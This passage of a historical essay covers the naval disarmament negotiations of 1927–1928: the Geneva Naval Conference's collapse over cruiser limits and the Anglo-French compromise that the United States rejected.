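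Italy objected to the French draft's separation of home and colonial ships, holding more strictly than France to an undivided total. Paul-Boncour soon gave up the distinction. *The Geneva Conference* reported that, at about the same time, Cecil gave way on crews, agreeing that Britain would accept limits on naval and air personnel if all the other parties agreed and the dominions could decide about their own forces. Neither man had given way on how to count ships.

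The Americans mostly withheld their position on tonnage and left others to argue for categories. They had less need to win the argument in the Commission because the United States had called its own naval conference for June with two other powers, both of which preferred categories.

### Two versions in one text

By 13 April the Commission had given up hope of a naval agreement. It decided to break for a week and then draft a report setting out where the delegates agreed and disagreed. When the session ended on 26 April, the text still contained both the British and French versions of the naval clauses, which the delegates were to take up again at a second reading.

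Nobody was sure when the Commission would meet again. Cecil had told journalists that it might adjourn until November, The Spectator expected to wait until the following year, and TIME described the adjournment as indefinite. Cecil said that the session had proved disarmament to be "a practical policy", which The Spectator thought too flattering. The *Morning Post*'s Geneva correspondent was harsher. In a dispatch that the Australian and New Zealand Cable Association carried in *The League of Nations* (1927), he wrote that the constructive results consisted chiefly of revealing almost insuperable difficulties. He added that everyone admitted the American conference would largely determine whether the League's scheme went any further.

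### Why France and Italy declined Coolidge's conference

President Coolidge had proposed that conference on 10 February, before either draft appeared. He invited the other four Washington powers to negotiate limits on the smaller ships at Geneva, while the Preparatory Commission continued its general work.

France refused in its reply of 15 February, most of which concerned the League. The government argued that a separate conference would take an essential question away from the Commission and let five powers settle principles that other states would have to accept without having discussed them. This had been defensible for battleships, which few other states owned, but every navy had an interest in the smaller ships. The French also pointed to the failure of the 1924 Rome meeting and saw no reason to expect a better result from a second agreement made without the smaller naval powers.

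The note also said that French delegates had secured acceptance of two principles in the technical committees: that naval limits had to take account of armies and air forces, and that each power should have a total tonnage to divide as it needed. The American proposal set both aside, so France could accept it only by publicly contradicting itself. The note made the experts' decision on tonnage sound more settled than it was, since their vote was not binding. But France had taken a public position, and Coolidge was asking it to negotiate on another basis.

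The Americans tried to answer this. In early March, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Limitation* (1927) reported that the French mistakenly believed Washington wanted a ratio for smaller ships like the one for capital ships. In a memorandum to Paris later that month, the US State Department (1927) said that the United States had no preconceived ratio for French tonnage and that each power could take whatever position it thought best for its own protection. It added that talks at Geneva would help the League, not undermine it. American diplomats delivered the replies to the French and Italian foreign ministers on 14 March, according to the United Press Association's *To France and Italy* (1927). On these terms, France could have attended the Geneva talks and argued for total tonnage.

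Washington would also have welcomed observers, but TIME found that the Paris and Rome newspapers mostly opposed sending any. France refused a second time in a note that the Gisborne Times' *France Dogmatic* (1927) reported from Paris on 5 April. France would not send even an observer, arguing that this would weaken the League's authority, and insisted that naval, military and aerial armaments were inseparable. No American concession on tonnage could have met that last objection, because any purely naval conference would treat naval armaments separately.

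France's choice of forum was hard to separate from its preference for total tonnage. It had found a majority for that method in the Commission's naval committee, but in a conference of five it could have counted only on Italy, against three governments that preferred categories. French ministers seem to have worried about something like this. The Horowhenua Chronicle (1927) reported that when the cabinet discussed the American memorandum in mid-March, one objection to sending an observer was that he would be at a disadvantage in defending France's naval viewpoint. The dispute over how to count tonnage therefore gave France another reason to stay away, though France would probably have refused a purely naval conference anyway, given how firmly it tied the navy to land and air forces.

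Italy's formal reply resembled the French one. According to the Grey River Argus' *Italy's Attitude* (1927), Italy argued that limitation had to be universal to be effective, and that it could not safely limit a navy already too weak for its defence. Italy also complained of its unfavourable position in the Mediterranean, where other countries had more influence.

In private the Italians talked mainly about France. Dino Grandi, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, delivered the reply to Fletcher (1927), the American ambassador in Rome, and explained it. He said that relations with France were extremely delicate, and Fletcher gathered that no effective naval limits were possible in the Mediterranean until they improved. Fletcher also reported Grandi as saying that Italy expected France to extend the parity of 1922 to smaller ships, and that Italy did not want a new conference to put at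 risk the prestige and advantage it had won at Washington. The expectation was optimistic, given France's reluctance in 1921 to concede any further equality. But the fear of losing parity was reason enough for Italy to stay away, and Grandi did not mention total tonnage.

Britain and Japan accepted the invitation, and Coolidge went ahead with a three-power conference, due to open at Geneva on 20 June. According to the Wanganui Chronicle, Japan's premier had already told the upper house that taking part was no reason to postpone the government's naval bill, because the result could not be predicted.

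## The Geneva Naval Conference and the cruiser total, 1927

The conference opened in Geneva on 20 June 1927, with France and Italy present only as observers. Bridgeman led the British delegation with Cecil. Gibson and Admiral Jones represented the United States, and Admiral Saito, the governor-general of Korea, represented Japan with Viscount Ishii, the ambassador in Paris. All three governments preferred category limits to a single total for the whole navy, the issue that had divided the Preparatory Commission, but the same dispute arose within the cruiser category. The Americans wanted a single tonnage for cruisers that each navy could divide among large and small ships as it liked, which applied the French method to one category. The British wanted to treat large and small cruisers as separate types.

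### The cruiser fleets

Sources differ on how large the cruiser fleets were. Hall uses figures for 1926 from a naval yearbook. *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014) uses an official British return for 1 February 1927. Both sets of figures below include ships under construction.

| Power | Ships (Hall) | Tons (Hall) | Ships (Szudarek) | Tons (Szudarek) |
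|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 62 | 308,400 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 37 | 319,425 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 39 | 249,801 |

The ship counts are close, but the British tonnages differ by 72,000 tons, and on the lower figure the United States already had more cruiser tonnage than Britain. The lower figure is probably wrong, because it puts fourteen British cruisers under construction at 70,000 tons, or 5,000 tons each, while Hall counts eleven 10,000-ton ships among those Britain was building. Szudarek also gives a British total of about 380,000 tons elsewhere in the same article.

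British cruisers were mostly small. By Szudarek's figures, the completed ones averaged about 5,000 tons, compared with 8,400 for the American ones. But the newest British ships were 10,000 tons, the most the Washington Treaty allowed. According to Hall, Britain had eleven cruisers of this size under construction and two more authorised, Japan had six under construction and four planned, and the United States had two under construction and six authorised. Britain's 1925 programme provided for sixteen cruisers over five years, nine of them of 10,000 tons. The Americans therefore had some reason to be suspicious when the British argued for small cruisers at Geneva.

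Coolidge was under pressure to catch up in cruisers. Congress had authorised eight large cruisers in 1924, and when he left the last three out of his budget, Congress put the money back. In February 1927 supporters of a bigger navy tried to add ten more. Ronald Campbell of the British Foreign Office predicted that a fixed cruiser ratio would silence them and that a failed conference would make their case "unassailable".

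### Three plans prepared in secret

None of the three governments told the others what it would propose. Beatty thought the Americans had gained a great deal at Washington by keeping Hughes's plan secret until the opening day, and he wanted the same advantage. Baldwin, the prime minister, forbade Cecil to mention the British scheme to the American delegates at the Preparatory Commission.

Gibson proposed extending the 5:5:3 ratio to three types of auxiliary vessel.

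| Type | Britain and the United States, each (tons) | Japan (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 250,000–300,000 | 150,000–180,000 |
| Destroyers | 200,000–250,000 | 120,000–150,000 |
| Submarines | 60,000–90,000 | 36,000–54,000 |

A cruiser could be any surface warship of 3,000 to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Gibson offered to accept lower totals if the others would.

His text, which *Three Power Naval Conference* printed that summer in U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings, also included a temporary pool to ease the transition to the American plan's separate totals. While the navies came down to their new limits, Britain and the United States could each count cruisers and destroyers together, up to 550,000 tons, and Japan could do the same up to 330,000. Each navy would scrap the excess, choosing the ships itself, but could build replacements only within the separate ceiling for each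 type. A navy with too many cruisers and too few destroyers could thus keep some of its surplus cruisers until they wore out.

Bridgeman's plan contained no tonnage totals. He proposed the 5:5:3 ratio for heavy cruisers (10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns) and left their number for later agreement. All other new cruisers would be light cruisers, limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, and each power would have as many as it needed. He also wanted to reduce the size and guns of future battleships and keep them in service for twenty-six years instead of twenty. He had told his colleagues in London that the scheme would save over £5 million a year on battleships and cruisers in the 1930s. The Americans were surprised, because they had not come to discuss battleships and did not want to reopen the Washington Treaty without France and Italy.

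Light cruisers suited Britain partly because of its large merchant ships, though its delegates did not stress this. U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings pointed out that Britain had forty or more fast liners and other large merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns in wartime but not 8-inch ones. These ships would be worth much more in war if cruisers also carried 6-inch guns. The journal was openly hostile to the British plan, but Kellogg and the American admirals took the point about armed merchant ships seriously throughout the conference.

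Saito proposed to start from existing strength, but gave no figures. Each navy's limit would be the tonnage of its completed ships that were not yet due for replacement, plus the ships it was building, with some allowance for programmes already authorised. No power would adopt a new programme to increase its strength. Fanning notes that this would have preserved Japan's lead over the United States in cruisers. Japan also hoped to raise its share from 5:3 to 5:3.5. Its delegates disliked even hearing the old proportion, and at a meeting on 25 June a Japanese official joked about fining people five francs each time they said "ratio".

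### How the Admiralty reached seventy

Bridgeman did not say at first how many cruisers Britain needed. He meant to explain the number at a public session, where the Americans would have had to justify their own claim. But the Americans refused to discuss two classes of cruiser until they knew the British number, and on 28 June the British gave it in private. They wanted seventy cruisers, fifteen heavy and fifty-five light, totalling about 600,000 tons. Hall dates the announcement to 6 July, but Szudarek cites a British telegram of 29 June that already reported it.

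The Admiralty had derived the number in a memorandum of 14 April. It wanted five cruisers to accompany the battle fleet for every three battleships. Britain would eventually have fifteen battleships under the Washington Treaty, so it needed twenty-five fleet cruisers. The Admiralty wanted another forty-five to protect trade, for a total of seventy. It then allotted trade cruisers to the other two powers by ton-mileage, which combines the amount of shipping with the distance it covers, using the ships at sea on 1 April 1926.

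| Power | Battleships | Fleet cruisers | Ton-miles of shipping at sea (billions) | Trade cruisers | All cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 15 | 25 | 27.2 | 45 | 70 |
| United States | 15 | 25 | 12.4 | 22 | 47 |
| Japan | 9 | 15 | 3.8 | 6 | 21 |

The Admiralty began with forty-five trade cruisers for Britain and used ton-mileage only to scale that number down for the United States and Japan. It gave the Americans slightly more than the twenty that strict proportion would have allowed. Its memorandum called the British forty-five "absolute and not relative" and ruled out any reduction.

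Lord Jellicoe, a British admiral representing New Zealand, defended the figure of forty-five cruisers for guarding sea routes in a public session on 14 July. He said that twelve would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving thirty-three for 80,000 miles of routes, or one for about every 2,400 miles, which he rounded to 2,500. He did not explain why 2,500 miles was safe but 3,000 was not. He also conceded that the navy could not keep raiders out of ports beyond the Mediterranean, and Fanning thinks he showed only that seventy cruisers, or any other number, would be too few. Hall doubts the case on more basic grounds, since the wartime threat to British food supplies had come from submarines, and it was not cruisers that had beaten them.

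British ministers soon found that Britain's cruiser requirement depended on the size of other navies. On 4 July they reasoned that if the United States built seventy cruisers, Japan would demand fifty, and seventy would no longer be enough for Britain. Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, described this to Cecil as a "vicious circle". Churchill, who controlled the budget as chancellor of the exchequer, did not believe that seventy was the minimum. In November the government dropped two of the three cruisers it had planned for that year, which would have been reckless if Britain had needed the Admiralty's seventy to be safe.

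### Seventy ships and 400,000 tons

The British counted ships and the Americans counted tons, so each side found the other's demand hard to judge. Seventy cruisers come to 420,000 tons if each displaces 6,000, and to 700,000 if each displaces 10,000. By early July Kellogg had seen British totals ranging from 462,000 to 596,000 tons. He told Sir Esme Howard, the British ambassador, that accepting such figures would make his government a "laughing stock".

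On 5 July Jones raised the American offer to 400,000 tons of cruisers each for Britain and the United States until the end of 1936, calling this a "maximum effort to meet" the British view. Within that total he reserved the right to twenty-five ships of 10,000 tons, and wanted to be free to put 8-inch guns on the smaller cruisers as well. Bridgeman took the offer as an ultimatum.

Under the offer, Britain could match the twenty-five heavy cruisers and have 150,000 tons left, enough for another twenty-five cruisers of 6,000 tons each, bringing its total to fifty. If it built fewer heavy cruisers, it could have more ships, but the American fleet would outgun it at the same tonnage.

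By the end of July the British were ready to accept twelve heavy cruisers, which left fifty-eight light ones to make up the seventy. Hall recounts that the Americans put the heavy ships at 120,000 tons and the light ones at 306,000, for a total of at least 426,000. The light cruisers would average about 5,300 tons, since many were old and small.

| Fleet | Heavy cruisers | Light cruisers | All cruisers | Total tons |
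|---|---|---|---|---|
| British minimum in late July | 12 | 58 of about 5,300 tons | 70 | 426,000 |
| American limit with the American mix | 25 | 25 of 6,000 tons | 50 | 400,000 |
| American limit with the British mix | 12 | 53 of about 5,300 tons | 65 | 400,000 |

On these figures the two sides were 26,000 tons apart, or about five light cruisers, a surprisingly small gap for a conference to fail over. The gap would have widened as Britain replaced its old cruisers with larger ones, but from the start the two sides disagreed more about the number of heavy cruisers. The Americans asked for twenty-five, while the British wanted twelve.

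American officers wanted heavy cruisers because their navy had few overseas bases, and a large ship could cruise farther from home. Chamberlain answered that a 7,500-ton cruiser could steam 7,000 or 8,000 miles at cruising speed, and said that the American experts in Geneva had never claimed its range was too short. British officers worried that once one navy built many cruisers with 8-inch guns, every cruiser with 6-inch guns would be obsolete. Chamberlain argued that Britain would then have to build large ships too, and that its total tonnage would have to rise because it needed so many cruisers. If so, the seemingly low American total would have pushed Britain towards a higher one.

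### Pooling cruisers with other types

The delegates could not agree on a figure for cruisers alone, so they tried to include it in a larger total. On 8 July the Japanese suggested that each navy have a single total for cruisers and destroyers. Britain was ahead in cruisers and the United States in destroyers, so a combined total could be equal for both without either admitting inferiority in cruisers. Junior members of the three delegations, whom Bridgeman called the "Boy Scouts", turned the idea into a draft on 12 July. The British and Japanese revised it on 17 July, and Bridgeman presented a third version on 28 July.

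| Proposal | Types in the pool | Britain and the United States, each (tons) | Japan (tons) | Extra allowance for over-age ships | Limit on heavy cruisers (Britain, United States, Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese suggestion, 8 July | Cruisers, destroyers | 450,000 | 300,000 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Junior delegates, 12 July | Cruisers, destroyers | 550,000 | About 330,000 | 20% | 12, 12, 8 |
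| Anglo-Japanese, 17 July | Cruisers, destroyers | 500,000 | 325,000 | 25% | 12, 12, 8 |
| British, 28 July | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | 590,000 | 385,000 | 25% | 12, 12, 8 |

(Szudarek gives Japan's share in the junior delegates' draft as about three-fifths, while Hall gives it as half. Three-fifths is more likely, since Japan would hardly have entertained a lower ratio than the one it already disliked.)

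Under the scheme of 17 July, a navy could keep 125,000 tons of over-age ships, those old enough for replacement, on top of its 500,000 tons. This suited Britain well, because it could patrol its trade routes with old light cruisers and save its main tonnage for new ships. Bridgeman calculated that under the earlier draft of 12 July Britain could have twelve heavy cruisers, sixty light cruisers and fourteen squadrons of destroyers, which met the Admiralty's requirements.

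Bridgeman's plan of 28 July raised the total to 590,000 tons because it brought in submarines, with a ceiling of 90,000 tons for Britain and the United States. A navy that built all its submarines had 500,000 tons left for cruisers and destroyers, exactly as before. One that built fewer could put the difference into cruisers. If c, d and s are a navy's tonnages of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, the main rules for Britain and the United States were:

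- c + d + s ≤ 590,000
- s ≤ 90,000
- no more than twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns, apart from a few existing ships.

This was a mixed cap, and Britain had spent April opposing the French version of one. The British change of mind was smaller than it looks, because tonnage could move from submarines into cruisers but no navy could exceed 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain would still have had the protection it had wanted against a sudden increase. It would also have been glad to see submarines abolished, and it stood to gain more than anyone from turning submarine tonnage into cruisers.

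Pooling cruiser and destroyer tonnage nearly settled the question of totals. On 14 July Gibson said that he could consider between 450,000 and 550,000 tons for the two classes together, and that the Americans could probably complete an agreement if the British and Japanese reached one. Three days later the British and Japanese settled on 500,000 tons, the middle of his range, with over-age ships allowed in addition.

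But a pool also makes the mix of ships more important. A navy free to use 500,000 tons as it liked could have built fifty heavy cruisers and no destroyers. The British and Japanese therefore attached a limit on heavy cruisers and a rule that any other new cruiser could displace no more than 6,000 tons and carry 6-inch guns. Gibson had said that the number of heavy cruisers was negotiable once the delegates had set the tonnage, but he would not accept the rule on guns. On 28 July he told the British that he had no authority to sign a treaty that limited new cruisers to guns smaller than 8 inches.

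The argument about a cruiser total ended as an argument about whether light cruisers could carry 8-inch guns or only 6-inch ones, which was still an argument about categories. If they could carry 8-inch guns, a limit on heavy cruisers would not restrict very much, and all cruisers would in effect belong to one class again, as the Americans had proposed in June. If they could not, there would be two classes, with a fixed number of ships in the one the Americans valued most.

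### The Cabinet recalls its delegates

The British delegates also had to negotiate with their own government. On 29 June the Cabinet had agreed to say publicly that Britain would build the cruisers it needed and would not require the United States to have fewer. Bridgeman went further and told the Associated Press that the Americans could build up to parity with Britain in any type of warship. Beatty protested on 4 July that Britain had accepted parity only for the battle fleet. The same day, the Cabinet heard that equal numbers would favour the Americans, who could concentrate their cruisers while Britain had to spread its own around the world. In a memorandum of 29 June, Churchill had already argued that real parity was impossible between a power that depended on its navy for its life and one that kept a navy only for prestige.

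On 15 July the British government told its delegates that it could accept a ratio for heavy cruisers but no permanent tonnage limit for all classes of ships, "whether specified in classes or lumped together". Cecil was dismayed. He wrote to Chamberlain that Bridgeman had already promised parity, and that the Americans were unlikely to agree to limit the large cruisers that inconvenienced Britain while leaving unlimited the small ones that mattered to Britain.

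The Anglo-Japanese scheme reached London a couple of days after these instructions went out. Beatty rejected it, and on 19 July the government summoned Bridgeman and Cecil home. Bridgeman explained that Admiral Field and the naval staff in Geneva fully accepted the scheme, but Beatty would not give way. He warned that if Britain accepted equal totals until 1936, other governments would treat them as a precedent afterwards. He also thought Japan's share, at 5:3.25, was too high.

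The ministers eventually approved the pooled total, with submarines added. On 26 July, three days after Baldwin had left for Canada, they split over guns. Ten insisted that light cruisers carry nothing larger than 6-inch guns until 1936. Six, including Bridgeman, Cecil, Balfour and Chamberlain, would have let the delegates accept, as a last resort, a treaty that lasted only until 1931 and allowed 8-inch guns on all cruisers. Cecil asked for the minutes to record that he might resign if the conference failed on this point.

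The next day Chamberlain and Lord Salisbury read a statement to the two houses of Parliament, saying that Britain could make a temporary arrangement about light cruisers but would not let it appear to be "an immutable principle". The statement was a compromise between supporters and opponents of parity in London, but in Washington it sounded like a retreat from what Bridgeman had promised. When Bridgeman returned to Geneva, he found the Americans firmer. Kellogg said that the United States would never limit one class of cruiser and not another. The British had brought back a plan that limited both classes, within the pool, but Kellogg told the press that it was even worse than their earlier one.

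### The collapse of 4 August

Bridgeman suggested looking for a gun calibre between 6 and 7.5 inches. Beatty objected to the cost and inconvenience of a new calibre, and on 29 July the Cabinet left its instructions unchanged.

Allen Dulles, a young lawyer advising the American delegation, then proposed an escape clause. The powers would agree on a cruiser total without the restriction on guns. A power that felt threatened by the ships another was building could call a new conference and, if that failed, leave the treaty after a year's notice. The British feared that they would be accepting the American terms in return for only a right to complain about the results. Cecil supported an amended version that required any power wanting guns larger than 6 inches on its new cruisers to call the conference itself. He telegraphed that he would resign if the Cabinet made no concession.

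The Cabinet refused on 3 August, rejecting Dulles's clause outright. Admiral Madden, who had just succeeded Beatty, warned that even under the amended version the Americans might call a conference and then start building 8,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, making obsolete any 6-inch cruisers Britain had built in the meantime. Churchill and two other ministers threatened to resign if Britain gave way on the 6-inch gun, so Chamberlain, in charge while Baldwin was away, faced resignations whatever he decided.

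On 2 August the Japanese had made one more attempt, proposing to set aside ideal totals and limit building until the end of 1931. Britain and Japan would complete only the programmes they had already approved, the United States would promise not to build beyond British strength, and the limits of twelve, twelve and eight heavy cruisers would remain. Light cruisers could be as large as 8,000 tons. Cecil had suggested something similar in July, when he offered to hold cruisers to 400,000 tons until 1931 but said that Britain could not go below 465,000 if the limit ran to 1936. The British Cabinet was willing to consider the Japanese proposal with changes, largely because it wanted to stay on good terms with Japan. The Americans would discuss it only if Britain also accepted 400,000 tons of cruisers, and the British delegates refused. The Admiralty calculated that 400,000 tons would give Britain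 twelve heavy cruisers and thirty-five light ones of 8,000 tons, a total of forty-seven, which was the number it had thought sufficient for the United States.

On the morning of 4 August the British offered to sign a treaty covering only heavy cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Americans refused to sign anything without a cruiser total. The delegations made their closing speeches that afternoon and formally adjourned the conference, which never met again.

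The conference produced some useful technical work, though none of it took effect. Naval experts had agreed on a maximum of 1,500 tons for ordinary destroyers, 1,850 tons for the larger destroyers that led flotillas, and 1,800 tons for submarines, with 5-inch guns for all of them. They had also agreed not to limit very small, slow and lightly armed ships. *The Onset of Naval Deadlock, June–August 1927* (1984) considers this a good deal of progress, and the parties did have little trouble with the ships that only France and Italy had made controversial.

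Cecil resigned on 9 August, and the news became public on 30 August. In November he told the House of Lords that Churchill bore much of the responsibility. The American naval committees meanwhile took up a bill for seventy-one new ships, including twenty-five heavy cruisers, as Campbell had more or less predicted in February.

### Why the conference failed

Historians agree that the cruiser dispute ended the conference but disagree about why nobody could resolve it. David Carlton, whose 1968 article was the first to use the British archives, especially Cecil's letters, called the conference "one of the most dramatically unsuccessful international gatherings of the twentieth century" (quoted in Szudarek). Later historians have blamed Churchill and Beatty, the British government as a whole, or mainly the United States.

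Contemporaries preferred to blame the failure on poor preparation. Chamberlain admitted a few days after the collapse that it had been a great mistake to go to Geneva without first exchanging ideas. Communication during the conference was little better. Kellogg told Howard on 14 July that he had never heard of the American claim to twenty-five heavy cruisers. Hall concludes that Gibson had failed to report it, but Szudarek points to a telegram Gibson sent on 5 July, so Kellogg was either badly briefed or pretending. Surprise can explain only the first few weeks, however, because by mid-July each government knew what the others wanted and the talks still failed. Bridgeman even thought that earlier disclosure would have prevented the conference altogether, and he may have been right.

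Fanning puts more weight on the admirals, and has good evidence on the American side. Gibson drafted a telegram suggesting fifteen heavy cruisers instead of twenty-five, but Jones and Admiral Schofield, another member of the delegation, persuaded him not to send it. Schofield remarked that they "could quite well afford to break up the conference". Hall also describes the civilians in Geneva as too junior or too unsure of support at home to overrule their experts. This explanation works less well for Britain, where the admirals disagreed with one another. Field accepted a compromise that Beatty opposed, and civilian ministers took the decisive vote on 6-inch guns. Churchill opposed treaty parity as firmly as any admiral, although he distrusted the Admiralty's figures.

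Domestic politics limited what either government could accept. Coolidge wanted a success that would spare him a large building programme, and neither he nor Congress was willing to pay for a fleet at the British level. Kellogg believed the Senate would never ratify a 6-inch limit. American shipbuilders also employed a lobbyist, William Shearer, to feed anti-British material to reporters in Geneva. He greatly annoyed the British delegates, but Fanning finds that he had little effect on the negotiations.

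Hall sees the fundamental obstacle as the conflict between parity and the British doctrine of requirements. Britain held that it needed more cruisers than the United States, and the United States would not sign a treaty that gave it fewer. A treaty could satisfy both only by setting the shared total high enough for Britain, a total the Americans considered absurd for a disarmament conference. Szudarek traces this conflict to the old quarrel over blockade and neutral shipping, which gave each side a reason to want cruisers that could face the other's. This is plausible, and Howard reported in July that some senators were thinking along these lines, but its importance is hard to judge because the Americans did not argue it openly at Geneva. Szudarek also thinks agreement was impossible after the recall because most of the Cabinet preferred a breakdown to the American terms.

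The method of counting contributed to the failure, though less than the dispute over parity did. One side counted ships and the other tons, which made the British demand look even larger than it was. The American insistence on a single class of cruisers mattered more, because it would have left the United States free to choose large ships, which the British feared. But the delegates also tried separate cruiser totals, three kinds of pool and a limit on building programmes, and none produced a treaty, even though the pools brought the tonnages close together. The British instructions of 15 July had also ruled out a permanent total in any form, an obstacle that no method of counting could have removed. In 1930, under new governments, Britain and the United States agreed to separate tonnages for cruisers with 8-inch and 6-inch guns, the division on which the Geneva talks had broken down.

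## The Anglo-French compromise and the American shift, 1928–1929

When the Preparatory Commission broke up in April 1927, its president, Loudon, asked the governments to settle their differences in private. Britain and France did so in the summer of 1928, on terms that the United States and Italy refused. *Disarmament and Security*, a chapter of Toynbee's (1929) annual survey of international affairs, gives the fullest contemporary account of the talks.

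On 9 March 1928 Chamberlain gave Briand, now the French foreign minister, a new Admiralty plan. It set separate limits for capital ships, carriers, cruisers of 7,000 to 10,000 tons, surface ships under 7,000 tons, and submarines. A navy could move tonnage from a higher class to a lower one, though not out of capital ships or carriers, and submarines could not exceed a set share of its total. Britain had rejected the French compromise of 1927, which let governments redistribute their tonnage, but less than a year later the Admiralty was offering a restricted form of redistribution. The 7,000-ton dividing line also revived the split between large and small cruisers that the Americans had refused at Geneva.

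The French did not accept this plan as it stood. In early June their naval expert, Commandant Deleuze, acting on his own initiative, suggested to the British Vice-Admiral Kelly that a treaty should limit only surface ships with guns above 6 inches. This would leave light cruisers unlimited, which was more than the Admiralty had asked for, since its own plan would have put some ceiling on them.

British ministers had reasons to want a deal with France. A general election was approaching, and Chamberlain had warned them that Germany might repudiate the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles if the Commission made no progress (British Cabinet, *Reduction and Limitation of Armaments*, 1928). They also worried that France might reach an agreement with the United States instead. *The Anglo-French Compromise on Arms Limitation, 1928* (Carlton, 1969) quotes Chamberlain's recollection that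 a Cabinet committee thought it "better to have one friend and so be two against two".

### Four classes and a common ceiling

The two governments settled the terms in notes of 28 June, 20 July and 28 July. Chilton (1928), the British chargé d'affaires in Washington, and his French colleague Sartiges (1928) then each sent Kellogg a summary.

| Type of ship | Limit |
|---|---|
| Capital ships | Washington totals, to be extended to other navies |
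| Aircraft carriers over 10,000 tons | Washington totals, to be extended to other navies |
| Surface ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns above 6 and up to 8 inches | Common maximum, with a declared figure for each navy |
| Submarines over 600 tons | Common maximum, with a declared figure for each navy |
| Light cruisers, destroyers, submarines of up to 600 tons | None |

The disarmament conference would set one maximum tonnage for heavy cruisers and another for large submarines, with the same limits for all powers. Each government would then declare the tonnage it intended to have of each type, up to the maximum, and could not exceed the declared figure while the convention lasted.

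The demands of 1927 show how this might have worked. The United States had asked for twenty-five heavy cruisers, or 250,000 tons, and Britain had been ready to accept twelve, or 120,000 tons. Unless the Americans reduced their demand, M would have had to be at least 250,000 tons. Japan, France and Italy could each have declared as much, whereas the Washington ratio would have held Japan to 150,000. A maximum that high would not have restricted any navy that wanted fewer cruisers than the United States, so most navies would have been limited only by d, which each chose for itself.

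The text agreed by the two governments, which Chilton passed on, had each power declare its figures at the final conference, where others could bargain over them. In the American translation of Sartiges's note, the powers declare their figures before the conference. This was probably a slip, but declaring figures early would have encouraged each government to name a high one in case its rivals did the same.

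The scheme differed from both the global tonnage and the category limitation that the two sides had argued for in 1926. It lacked the total for each navy that France had wanted, and it left several types of ship unlimited, whereas Britain's 1927 draft had covered every type. London and Paris had reached agreement largely by leaving out the ships that each most wanted to build.

### What Britain and France gave up

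Britain kept the right to build any number of cruisers with 6-inch guns, which protected the Admiralty's figure of seventy from foreign objection. France could build any number of submarines under 600 tons, on the theory, recorded in the British Cabinet minutes of July, that boats of that size were defensive. France also escaped a ratio in the new classes because the maximum was the same for every power, an arrangement the minutes call "universal parity".

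The exemption for small submarines undercut Britain's best argument for categories, which concerned escorts. The 45,000 tons that country A moved from battleships to submarines in the earlier example would be enough for seventy-five 600-ton boats, and under the compromise A could build them without giving up anything. Such boats had a short range, but Britain's busiest shipping lanes were close to France. According to Hansard, David Lloyd George, the former prime minister, complained in the Commons that the exempt submarines would be within perhaps an hour's sailing of British trade routes.

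Lord Cushendun had replaced Cecil at Geneva and took charge of the Foreign Office in August, when Chamberlain fell ill. He defended the terms in the House of Lords on 7 November (Hansard, *Naval Armaments Anglo-French Proposals*). He admitted that unlimited small submarines in the Channel would be a "very great danger" in a war with France. But he said France could already build as many as it liked, and the critics were comparing the compromise with an ideal that nobody had achieved. He argued that "half a loaf is better than no bread", because the compromise would have added two limited classes to the two already limited at Washington.

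Cushendun was right about the legal position, since no treaty restricted French submarine numbers in 1928. However, a convention that exempted small submarines would have made them harder to limit later and pushed builders towards boats just under 600 tons. The value of a partial limit also depended on the level of the common maximum, and nobody had proposed a figure.

### The army reserves

The other part of the bargain concerned trained reserves, the men in countries with conscription who had finished their service but could still be recalled. Britain had wanted the Commission to count them when it compared armies, and France had refused. Lloyd George reckoned that they made up more than three-quarters of the armies of Europe.

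In its note of 28 June, Britain told the French that a concession on classifying warships would enable it to drop its opposition on reserves. Cushendun acknowledged the link in an official account published in October, which the newspaper report *Cards on the Table* quotes. Carlton adds that the French note of 20 July, which Britain accepted, explicitly included the concession. He also compared the full record of Chamberlain's 9 March meeting with Briand to the published version, and found that the government had cut passages without saying so. Even in the published version, Chamberlain told Briand that Britain could not yield on reserves without a similar concession on ships.

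Cushendun nevertheless denied that Britain was committed. On 10 August he told Atherton (1928), the American chargé in London, that he did not feel the two governments had reached any agreement on reserves, and that Britain had only indicated that it might withdraw its objection if the naval talks progressed. In November he told the Lords that there were "no commitments of any sort or kind". He added that Cecil had been ready to give way on reserves in 1927, and Cecil interrupted to say that this had been on condition that he got his way on naval matters.

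The documents leave little doubt that the two governments made a conditional exchange. Cushendun's denial was misleading in August but defensible by November, because by then the naval half of the exchange had failed and Britain owed nothing. Britain was also giving up very little because, as Cushendun told Atherton in an aside, it could probably never have sustained the objection. The concession mattered more to Germany, which the peace treaty had limited to a small army without conscription, and to Italy, France's neighbour.

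### How the terms came out

Chamberlain announced on 30 July that Britain and France had reached a compromise, but would not disclose its terms until the other naval powers had seen them. French newspapers wrote that it had far-reaching importance, and some claimed that the two countries would pool their navies. Both governments were meanwhile preparing to sign the Kellogg Pact, a treaty renouncing war. Toynbee thought the timing did particular harm in the United States, where people contrasted Kellogg's open diplomacy with secret technical bargaining.

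On 22 September the *New York American*, a Hearst newspaper, printed a French circular letter summarising the terms. According to Carlton, Washington had received its first frank account of the deal on reserves the day before, seven weeks after the original announcement. Britain sent the full notes to Washington, Tokyo and Rome in confidence on 26 September. The *Echo de Paris* published long summaries of them on 5 October, and London and Paris then released the documents.

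Kelly later blamed the failure on Chamberlain's announcement and said that private soundings could have won over the Americans and Italians. Carlton finds this implausible. The secrecy made the reception worse, but both governments objected to the terms themselves. When Kellogg's department received the full notes, it barely changed the reply it had already drafted, and Kellogg (1928) told his embassies to delete a few phrases about not knowing the whole text.

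### The American, Italian and Japanese replies

Kellogg had been doubtful from the start. In August he wrote to Coolidge that the British note proposed no total tonnage or ratio and was "somewhat obscure". His formal reply of 28 September objected that the scheme would "impose restrictions only on types peculiarly suitable to American needs" and leave other effective warships unlimited. The Evening Post's *Naval Limits* (1928) reported his argument that cruisers and destroyers with 6-inch guns had great offensive value, especially for a country with bases around the world. He obviously meant Britain. Leaving so many ships unlimited would also encourage competition and save nobody any money.

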